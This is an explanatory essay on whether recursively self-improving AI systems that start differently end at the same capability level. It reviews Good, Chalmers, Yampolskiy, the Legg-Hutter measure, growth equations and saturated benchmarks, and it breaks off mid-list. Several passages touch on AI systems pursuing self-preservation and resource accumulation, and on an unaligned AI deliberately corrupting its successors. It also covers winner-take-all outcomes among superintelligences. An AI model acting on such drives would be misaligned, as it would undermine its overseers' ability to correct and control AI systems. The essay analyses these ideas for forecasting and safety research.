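# Do self-improving AI systems that start differently end at the same level of capability?

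## What the convergence assumption says and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. This produces a chain of AI systems in which each one, with or without human help, builds or modifies the next. The starting system, which older texts call the seed AI, is the first AI in the chain together with its design, training data and resources. AI systems already do parts of this work, such as writing code for new AI systems, searching for faster algorithms and running experiments on how to improve models. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI do more of the work of building its successor.

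Anyone who forecasts where such a process leads needs a view about where it stops. A popular view is that physics and mathematics set a maximum, and that every chain that keeps improving will reach it, whatever it started from. This is the convergence assumption or, more precisely, the claim that a chain's final level (the level of capability it approaches in the long run) does not depend on its starting system.

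The assumption is that all chains end at the same level, a common ceiling. This is easy to confuse with the much safer claim that there is an upper bound, a level no chain can exceed. An upper bound can hold for every chain even if none of them comes near it. For example, no human will ever run 100 metres in one second, but we can't infer from that how fast two particular runners will end up. For the chains to share a ceiling, something must also bring them all to the same level.

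### Good's argument and Chalmers's induction

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) described the chain in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

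No end point follows from this argument. Good acknowledged that he could say little about the later stages, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He writes AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator (which may be a human), and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The argument then has three steps:

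1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist too.
3. If AIₙ exists for every n, there will be AI++.

It follows by mathematical induction that AI+ leads to AI++. Defeaters are anything that keeps a system from using an ability it has, such as a disaster, a ban, or unwillingness to build a successor.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 depends on the units, because small increases might never add up to a large one, however many there are. Chalmers therefore treats δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, 49 generations are then enough. The argument thus depends almost entirely on step 2, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase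 in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A system 10 percent more intelligent than its maker must be able to design something at least 10 percent better than the best its maker could design.

Chalmers names several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have upper limits, it may correlate poorly with design ability, or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent gain yields 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

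If returns diminish so that the first generation gains 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain approaches about 21 percent, however many generations follow. A chain that starts at 100 on some scale levels off near 121, and a chain with the same returns that starts at 200 levels off near 243. Neither chain has reached a physical limit, and their final levels differ only because their starting points did.

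The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a version of this point, objecting that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already exclude such a series, since every step is at least δ. He is formally right, but the question then becomes whether the next system in the series exists at all. Chalmers grants this, calling the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretting that none of his commentators focused on it.

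The induction therefore does not establish where chains end. If the proportionality thesis held without limit, intelligence would rise without limit and there would be no final level. If the thesis fails somewhere, a chain levels off around the point where it fails for that chain. Chalmers reasonably assumes only what he needs, which is that the thesis holds within some class of systems for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. This leaves open whether the thesis fails at the same level of intelligence in every class.

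He writes that physical law rules out infinite growth, but that there is some reason to think the process might push both speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible. This is close to the convergence assumption, though he says only that it might happen. He also considers the worry that a chain could get stuck at a local maximum (a design that no small change improves, although better designs exist elsewhere). He replies that the space of possible minds has a great many dimensions and paths, and that a designer can jump to a distant region as well as make small improvements. From this he concludes that chains can get far beyond ordinary human capacities, but not that they reach the highest possible level.

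### Yampolskiy's convergence theory

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the hint into an explicit claim. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, proposed that all RSI systems that attempt to achieve superintelligence will converge to the same software architecture, regardless of the design of the seed AI. He gave nearly the same passage in a shorter paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. The reasoning fits in four steps:

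1. An upper limit to intelligence exists.
2. Different chains eventually reach it, probably by different routes.
3. To gain speed, the systems at the limit try to minimise the size of their source code.
4. Each of them eventually discovers the smallest program with that level of ability, which is the same program for all.

Yampolskiy adds that a smart enough system might deduce this program directly from basic physics and the theory of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output). The end product would be a computable relative of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a superintelligent agent that no computer can run.

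Both papers have a section headed "RSI Convergence Theorem", but neither section contains a proof, so the heading is the only basis for citing the result as a theorem. In the text, Yampolskiy refers to a thought experiment and a hypothesis, says "we will call this intuition" RSI Convergence Theory, and then discusses its consequences.

He supports step 1 by arguing that software needs hardware, that the speed of light and quantum noise limit what hardware can do, and that the matter in the universe is finite. He also reports the opposing view that if intelligence is the ability to find patterns in data, intelligence has no upper limit, because there is always a pattern with more variables.

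The sentence gives no argument for step 2. It assumes that because a limit exists, the chains will reach it, and so treats an upper bound as a shared endpoint. In the conclusion of the longer paper, Yampolskiy makes a milder version of the same jump when he describes the limits as ones toward which "any successful RSI system will asymptotically strive to grow". Because this covers only "successful" systems, a chain that stalled halfway could never be a counterexample.

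He returned to the point two years later in an exchange with Toby Walsh, who had argued that an AI might improve itself an infinite number of times and still gain only a bounded amount. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can still add up without bound. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes every finite number, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 2. Knowing that the gains in a chain of improvements diminish is therefore not enough to tell whether their total is bounded. In the same paper, Yampolskiy holds that a superintelligence could potentially improve its successor up to any theoretical or physical limit. He concedes that the possibility of such improvement is speculative and that the limits may be too far off to reach in practice, in which case they would not make different systems equally capable.

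Step 3 has a different weakness: shorter programs are not generally faster. A program that stores a large table of answers is long but fast, while one that works out each answer by trying every possibility may be a few lines long but very slow. Pressure for speed could just as well push a system toward more code.

Yampolskiy himself lists three cases in which convergence fails or may fail:

- Intelligence is unbounded, so there is no top level for the chains to meet at.
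- Many programs have the maximum ability and all have the same Kolmogorov complexity, so there is no single smallest one.
- The systems are not general intelligences, and their designs suit different environments.

A tie between equally short programs leaves the chains with different code but the same capability, so a forecaster who cares only about capability can ignore it. Specialisation is a more serious problem for the convergence assumption. If one chain has become superb at protein chemistry and another at courtroom argument, each may be at the top of its own field, but it is unclear whether they are at the same level of capability.

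The list omits the chain that gets stuck, which is odd because Yampolskiy describes earlier in both papers how this could happen. Undetected bugs might build up from generation to generation until the software breaks down, or a system might become complex faster than it becomes able to understand itself. The longer paper gives an example from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in which a program that speeds up other programs is run on its own code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. In the convergence passage itself, Yampolskiy remarks that the stable attractors among possible minds (the states that a changing system settles into and does not leave) probably include sub-human ones. A chain that settled there would end far below the limit, which would contradict step 2.

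### Same capability, same architecture, same goals

Yampolskiy's theory is about architecture, while the assumption in forecasts is usually about capability. The shorter of his two papers also postulates that goals converge. People often run these claims together, and they need separating:

- Same capability: the chains end up able to do the same things equally well.
- Same architecture: the chains end up as the same program, or nearly so.
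- Same goals: the chains end up pursuing the same ends.

Checkers, Yampolskiy's example of a completely solved problem, shows that two programs can be alike in capability, architecture or goals without being alike in all three. Suppose two programs play perfectly, so that neither can ever lose. One looks up each position in an enormous table, while the other stores almost nothing and searches the possible continuations at every move. They are equally capable at checkers and neither can improve, yet their code has almost nothing in common. Now suppose a copy of the table program has one line changed so that it picks the worst available move instead of the best. The copy has the same information about every position and almost the same architecture as the original, but the opposite goal.

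Two systems can be equally capable and still have different architectures or goals. Sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee equal capability either, since a program can generally do more on ten times the hardware.

Yampolskiy's case for goal convergence is that basic economic drives, such as accumulating resources and preserving oneself, will affect every system. But those drives are means, and systems that share them may still have different ends, just as two people who both save half their income may have entirely different plans for the money. Chalmers traces the underlying dispute to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, a system can hold any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, so sufficiently intelligent systems might come to reject their makers' values. Chalmers leans toward Hume but isn't certain. If Hume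 is right, chains could reach the same level of capability while their goals stay as far apart as when they began.

The distinction between the claims about capability, architecture and goals matters because they support different inferences. Yampolskiy infers from convergence that a single decision-making agent would control everything, and that superintelligences that have never been in contact would cooperate, because each would realise that the other is the same agent and could simulate it perfectly. Those inferences require the systems to be the same program. Equal capability alone would be just as consistent with two evenly matched systems at war. A forecast of how capable AI will become needs only the capability claim, which could still be true if the claims about architecture and goals were refuted.

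### What depends on the answer

The capability claim often goes unstated. In August 2026, Ord observed that discussions of recursive self-improvement "sometimes tacitly assume" that only the limits of intelligence itself would halt an intelligence explosion, and then model the resulting system as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. He thinks an explosion might level off significantly below those limits, and he lists limitations inherent in the starting AI among the possible ceilings. He leaves open whether all explosions must end at the same level.

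A forecaster who accepts the convergence assumption can ignore a chain's history and work out its end state from physics and mathematics. Without the assumption, the end state could lie almost anywhere below the physical limit, and the details of the starting system help predict where. Ord warns that RSI would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Under a common ceiling, the rival eventually catches up unless the leader has used its head start to stop it. If final levels differ, the gap may be permanent. Developers' early choices about design and training data affect how soon a chain reaches a common ceiling but not its final capability, whereas without such a ceiling they may limit the capability of every later system. The goals of early systems could persist in either case. Chalmers expects that the values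 of early systems may well constrain those of the systems they create, and Ord raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

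## Stating the claim precisely and choosing a measure of capability

Let s be a starting system and Aₙ(s) the level of capability of the nth system in its chain. If Aₙ(s) approaches a limit as n grows, that limit is A*(s), the chain's final level. The convergence assumption holds for a class of starting systems if A*(s) = A*(t) for every s and t in the class. An upper bound is a number U such that Aₙ(s) ≤ U for every s in the class and every n.

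By a theorem of elementary calculus, any sequence that never falls and never exceeds some fixed number approaches a limit. So if physics limits capability to at most U and no chain ever gets worse, every chain approaches a final level of at most U, but that level can differ between chains. Suppose U is 100 and chains a and b both start at 40. Chain a gains 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, while chain b gains 25, then 12.5, then 6.25 and so on. Both rise in every generation and stay below 100, but a approaches 60 and b approaches 90. Even if someone proved that no chain can exceed 90, chain a would still approach 60.

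Convergence needs a further premise about the gains. It is enough to assume that for every level L below U there is some positive minimum gain, and that every chain still below L gains at least that much in each generation. Every chain then eventually reaches L. Since this holds for every L below U, all the chains approach U. The premise is weaker than the fixed minimum step δ in Chalmers's induction, because the guaranteed gain may shrink as a chain nears U. It is still a strong assumption, since it rules out any chain in the class running short of improvements before it gets close to U.

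The strength of the convergence assumption depends on the class of systems it covers. It is trivially true for a class with one member and false for the class of all programs, because some programs only copy themselves. Systems in a narrow class might also share a ceiling. Ord notes that even an optimal neural network may be far below the best intelligence that the same amount of computation could support. In that case, all chains confined to neural networks might end at the same level, while chains free to abandon that design might end at a higher one.

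### The Legg-Hutter score

So far A has been a number, but it isn't obvious what that number should measure. Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, argues that it is the ability to learn efficiently, so a system's capability has to be judged relative to the data and computation it used. The second is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they are.

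*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most ambitious attempt to measure capability with a single number. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expresses each part mathematically. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but a better agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

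The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π adds up its performance over every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Legg and Hutter require the total reward to be at most 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in nearly all the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher.

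AIXI is the uncomputable ideal agent that Yampolskiy saw as the model for the end product of RSI. It has the maximum score, provided that it and the score measure complexity on the same reference machine, a condition Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). At each step AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher weighted average reward across environments, though others can do better in particular ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, explain this sense of optimality in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

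Every chain therefore has an upper bound on this score, which follows from the definition alone, without any physics. The chains may still end at different levels. No computable system can equal AIXI. Systems with more computation can get closer to it, but Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force methods need very rapidly growing resources for each additional gain of the same size. A chain with finite resources stops short of the maximum, and how far short depends on its resources and how well it uses them.

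The score also has practical drawbacks. Nobody can compute it exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Its weights also poorly match what most forecasters care about. If describing one task takes 30 bits more than describing another, it counts about a billion times less. Two systems could therefore have almost the same score even if only one can design a vaccine. Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally, and they mention restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest, though a strict restriction would lose many of AIXI's guarantees.

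### Thinking faster and thinking better

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used much simpler worlds to illustrate a bounded measure, such as one in which the only activity is tic-tac-toe. Programs can easily learn the optimal strategy by playing against themselves, and nothing can behave more intelligently in that world than a program that follows it. Any chain of competent learners there ends at the same level, so the convergence assumption is true in that world.

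A world of chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game. Hutter treats this as infeasible in our universe, though he adds that there might just be enough matter to do it for chess, and probably not enough for Go. Chess programs can therefore get closer to perfect play without reaching it. Perfect play is as definite a bound here as in tic-tac-toe, but two chains of chess programs could stop improving at different distances from it.

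Hutter also distinguishes faster thinking from greater intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, the agent behaves as before. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can extract from limited information. Once a program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, extra speed can't improve its moves. Hutter writes that intelligences past such a limit can differ only in speed and in the information available to them.

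Chains that share a ceiling on quality can still differ greatly and permanently in speed. If two systems make equally good decisions but one makes them a million times faster, their capabilities are the same when measured by quality but very different when measured by work done per day. A forecast of scientific output or of the outcome of a conflict would need to account for speed.

Effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, is a popular measure partly because people can estimate it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it is currently growing about tenfold per year. But it measures an input to a system's thinking, and Ord doubts that unlimited effective compute would make current designs good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where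 answers are hard to rate cleanly. Two chains with equal effective compute could therefore differ a great deal in fields such as political judgement if only one had found a way to learn without automatically checked answers.

### Scales that create or remove an infinity

Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t, for t below 1. Progress is steady and ends at 1. Hutter then measures the same programs with the formula 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. A program at 0.9 now scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. As t approaches 1, the new score goes to infinity, although the programs and their games are the same on both scales. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5.

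Ord generalises the point using Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and other games. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. If chess programs gain 100 points a year, their progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and there is nothing about chess that makes one description more correct than the other. But if either measure grows without limit, so does the other. Ord calls measures with this property "similar".

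Reliability cannot exceed 100 percent, but as a system approaches that limit, the average time between its failures goes to infinity. Ord compares this to the infinity at the event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which physicists took decades to recognise as a product of the coordinates he had used. Likewise, time between failures can rise to infinity only because a system has become perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's test, but the system might still lack abilities that the test does not cover.

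The choice of scale also affects how large a gap looks. Suppose one system fails once in a million tasks and another once in a billion. Their success rates, 99.9999 percent and 99.9999999 percent, differ by less than 0.0001 percentage points, but the second system completes 1,000 times as many tasks between failures on average. Suppose each then takes on a project of a million such tasks, where a single failure ruins the result. If failures are independent, the first system has about a 37 percent chance of succeeding and the second about 99.9 percent.

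The convergence assumption can be true on one measure of capability and useless on another, even for the same systems. Suppose that after n generations the systems in one chain fail once in 2ⁿ tasks, and those in a second chain fail once in 1,000 × 2ⁿ. Both success rates approach 100 percent, so the two chains have the same final level on that measure. But the number of tasks per failure grows without limit in both chains, so neither has a final level on that measure, and the second chain's number is always 1,000 times the first's.

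If two chains have different finite final levels, a rescaling that keeps all systems in the same order and at distinct values can stretch or shrink the gap between those levels but cannot close it. However, two chains that grow without limit on one scale can share a final level on another, so forecasters should be most suspicious of convergence on measures that stop at 100 percent.

### How a saturated benchmark imitates convergence

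Most AI benchmarks stop at 100 percent, and in 2026 scores on one of them, ARC-AGI-3, rose from almost zero to 100 percent within eight months. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines each level's score as the square of a ratio: the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent. The rule caps the ratio at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the average, and caps each game's score at 100 percent. An AI that matches the human on every level therefore gets 100 percent, and so does one that needs only half as many actions.

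When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched, the best model scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026). On 3 September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported results for a new OpenAI model in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and its best score was 62.7 percent. It reached 99.9 percent with a provider adapter, software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

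ARC Prize ran the model at four reasoning effort settings. In the standard setup, scores rose with effort, from 38.6 percent at medium to 62.7 percent at maximum. With the adapter, all four settings scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, and maximum effort did slightly worse than the setting two steps below it. Someone who saw only the adapter scores could conclude that effort does not affect capability. The model also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, so the score had little room to rise. A successor that halved the number of actions again could gain at most a tenth of a percentage point.

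A successor arrived in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter, as Hamza Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A move from 99.9 to 100 percent looks like a chain that has reached its final level, but other tests showed that OpenAI's models were still improving:

- In the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 62.7 percent.
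- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps, OpenAI's results put it 5.2 percentage points ahead of its predecessor, as IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).
- In a test where models control a simulated humanoid robot, it scored 71.0 out of 100 and its predecessor 46.1, according to Liz Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

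Some parts of the robot test have the same problem. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot around a warehouse, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. These ties are almost no help in comparing the models, because the first task was too easy for all of them and the second was too hard.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate differences. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, against about 20 percent for the company's Fable models. But Opus 5 and Fable 5 were statistically tied on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof of this. To tell whether two systems really differ, a forecaster should compare them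 on several tests that neither has nearly solved, and look at raw counts of actions or failures as well as percentages.

### What to specify before testing the claim

Anyone who wants to rest a forecast on convergence should first answer four questions.

- Which measure of capability does the forecast need? It matters whether the measure has a maximum, whether speed counts, and which tasks it covers.
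- Which class of starting systems does the claim cover? "Language models that can already do most AI research" is a class for which someone could look for evidence. "Any seed AI" includes systems that never get started.
- Which resources are equal? Hardware, training data, access to experiments and human help can all separate two chains that would otherwise end at the same level. Even test settings matter: The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model scored 7.8 percent when the test software discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3 percent when OpenAI's own settings retained it.
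- What is the time span? Suppose two chains start at 50 and both approach 100, but one halves its remaining distance every month and the other every ten years. After five years one is practically at 100 and the other is at about 65.

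## Checking whether the growth equations allow one final level or several

Whether two chains approach the same level depends on how much each system can gain from the level it has reached. Growth equations describe this relationship. Ord starts from the form

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and f gives that rate for each level. If f(50) = 3 and time is in years, a system at level 50 is gaining 3 units per year. A chain rises while f is positive and stops where f is zero.

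A rising chain therefore ends at the first zero of f above its starting point. If f is a smooth curve, the gains shrink as the chain nears that level, so it gets ever closer without reaching it. The convergence assumption holds for two rising chains that obey the same law only if f has no zero between either starting point and the final level they share. For example, if f is zero at 60 and 100 and positive at every other level below 100, chains that start at 40 and 50 both end at 60, but one that starts at 70 ends at 100.

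The equation describes a system only by its level, so two systems at level 50 have identical futures, even if one has a better design or more training data. Anyone who uses the equation has therefore already accepted much of the convergence assumption. If design and data matter, each chain has its own f, and two chains that start at the same level can end at different levels.

### Logistic growth

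The best-known law with a ceiling is logistic growth, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). On its own, kA gives exponential growth. The factor in brackets is close to 1 when A is small and falls to zero as A approaches the ceiling K, so growth slows and stops. Biologists use the same equation for a population growing to fill its habitat.

If K is 100 and k is 1 per year, chains that start at 1 and 2 both approach 100, because f is positive at every level between 0 and 100. After five years they are at about 60 and 75, and after ten years both are above 99.5. By then the second chain's twofold lead has almost disappeared, though the first chain still reaches each level about eight months later.

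Ord generalises this to dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where f now stands for the forces that drive growth and g for a drag that starts near zero and increases. The chain stops at A*, the level where g equals f, however fast it grew before then. With a growth term of A² and no drag, capability would go to infinity in a finite time. Adding a drag of A³/100 makes the two terms equal at 100, and chains that start at 1 and 2 both end there.

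Ord suggests two sources of drag. As a system approaches the best possible use of its resources, it has less room to improve, and other chains with the same resources would face the same limit. A system's growing size or complexity may also slow its improvement, and could stop it well before it is optimal in any sense. This second kind of drag presumably depends on the design, so a chain with simpler code might get further. The drag may also exceed the growth term at one level and drop below it again at a higher one. A chain that starts beyond the first crossing can then end at a later one.

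### Gains that shrink with each generation

McDermott's objection to Chalmers concerned chains whose gains shrink exponentially. If the gains are 20 percent, 10 percent, 5 percent and so on, every chain ends at about 1.46 times its starting level, so chains that start at 1 and 2 end at about 1.46 and 2.91.

This law does not fit the form dA/dt = f(A), because the gain depends on how many generations have passed and not on the level. A chain that starts at 1 reaches 1.386 after three generations, and its next gain is 2.5 percent. A new chain that starts at 1.386 gains 20 percent in its first generation. Researchers could test for this difference by taking a system from a chain that has almost stopped improving, finding a newly designed system at the same level, and letting both try to improve. If the new system gains much more, the old chain has exhausted its own design rather than reached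 a ceiling that other chains would share.

Yampolskiy borrows an example from Heylighen in which a supercompiler speeds up its own code by perhaps 20 percent, then 3 percent, then not at all. These percentages are illustrative, not measured. The supercompiler stops improving at a fixed point, where it processes its own code and produces the same code.

At that point the supercompiler has no helpful rewriting rules left. A much faster program may exist, but it would need a different algorithm, which those rules can't produce. A supercompiler with more rules, or one that started with a better algorithm, would end at a different speed. Yampolskiy counts this kind of optimization as ordinary self-improvement. He reserves the term RSI for systems that also get better at improving, which in theory would not have diminishing returns. The distinction doesn't help forecasters much, because nobody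 can tell in advance which chains will meet his definition of RSI.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, derived a similar dependence on the start for language models that learn from their own answers. Their "solver" is the model when it answers a question directly. Their "verifier" is the same model when it writes several answers, scores them and picks the best. Training on the chosen answers improves the solver quickly and the verifier more slowly, so the gap between them narrows and progress stops. The equations are

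dUₛ/dt = −αE and dUᵥ/dt = −βE

where Uₛ and Uᵥ are the uncertainty of the solver's and the verifier's answers (lower is better), α is larger than β, and E increases with the gap Uₛ − Uᵥ.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and progress stops when the gap is zero. Two models both start with a solver at 10, but one has a verifier at 8 and the other has a verifier at 9. In the first model, the solver and verifier both end at 6, while in the second they both end at 8. The models answer questions equally well at first and follow the same equations, but the one that is better at judging its own answers ends at the better level, 6. A forecast based only on how well they answer questions at the start would miss this difference.

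Sun and colleagues found that exponential curves of the kind these equations predict matched the training of several language models. However, they chose the equations to fit observed behaviour and did not derive them from how neural networks learn. They also used uncertainty as a proxy for quality, although a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Their result concerns one training method with fixed rules, whereas a chain of AI researchers could change the method.

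### A gap that only some chains can cross

For a third case, let f(A) be proportional to −(A − 10)(A − 30)(A − 100), and suppose that developers always keep the best version so far. The sign of f depends on the level:

| Level of the system | Sign of f | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Positive | The chain rises to 10 |
| Between 10 and 30 | Negative | Every successor is worse, so developers keep the starting system |
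| Between 30 and 100 | Positive | The chain rises to 100 |

Chains that start at 5, 20 and 40 end at 10, 20 and 100. Any chain that starts between 10 and 30 stays at its starting level. All three chains have an upper bound of 100, but only the one that starts at 40 reaches it. The convergence assumption is therefore true for systems that start above 30 and no higher than 100, but false for any class that also includes systems that start at 30 or below.

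The mathematician John von Neumann suspected that self-reproducing machines have a boundary of this kind. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, he wrote that machines that build other machines degenerate below a critical size, while above it each can produce something more complex than itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) connects such a boundary to self-reference and investigates what formal capacity a system needs for its improvements to compound instead of degenerating. If there is such a boundary, the side a system starts on matters much more to a forecaster than its exact starting level.

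A chain that improves in separate generations can sometimes skip the gap. In Ord's discrete version of the equation, Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), each system gains f(Aₙ) in a single step. If the constant of proportionality in the example is 0.0001, the system at 5 gains about 1.2, and its chain rises gradually to 10 and stops. If the constant is 0.003, the same system gains about 36 and reaches 41, which is beyond the gap. The constant affects only the chain's speed in the continuous equation, but here it also affects where the chain ends.

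### The semi-endogenous growth model

Several recent models of RSI start from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive because researchers find the easier ideas first. With a constant number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than exponentially.

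AI changes this because better software also means more researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computation C multiplied by the efficiency of the software A. Ord puts L = CA into the equation and gets

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this has the form dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1 (λ > β), growth is hyperbolic and A goes to infinity in finite time. When r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

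None of these cases has a ceiling. As long as k and A are positive, kA^r is positive, so f never reaches zero. Even if r is −1, so that doubling A halves the rate of progress, A grows roughly as the square root of time and eventually passes every finite level. As Ord explains, diminishing returns can't stop growth in this model, but only because it uses a simple power law. A forecaster therefore can't use an estimate of r to decide whether chains share a final level. A modeller has to add a ceiling to get a final level, and the convergence assumption depends on whether that ceiling is the same for every chain.

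Past data may not reveal the ceiling either. At level 2, a logistic chain with a ceiling of 100 grows at 98 percent of its unconstrained rate, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 grows at 99.8 percent. Errors in measuring capability would easily hide that difference, although the final levels differ by a factor of ten.

Estimates of r are not always directly comparable, because papers define it differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same growth model but defines r as λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 and the other r is 1.2. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought (2025), cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of research input produces 1.2 doublings of software output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate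 corresponds to λ/β, and its range includes both accelerating and slowing growth.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which the difference between λ and β is 0.39 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If the doublings continued forever, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, so something outside the equation would have to stop the process before then.

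### Thresholds for self-sustaining growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares recursive self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further. Once k was above 1, the level kept climbing until they shut the reactor down.

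Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence, and describes three positions that people might hold:

- Fizzle (k below 1). Each further gain needs exponentially more computation, so self-improvement soon runs out.
- Combustion (k slightly above 1). The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI gradually speeds it up without any one system pulling far ahead.
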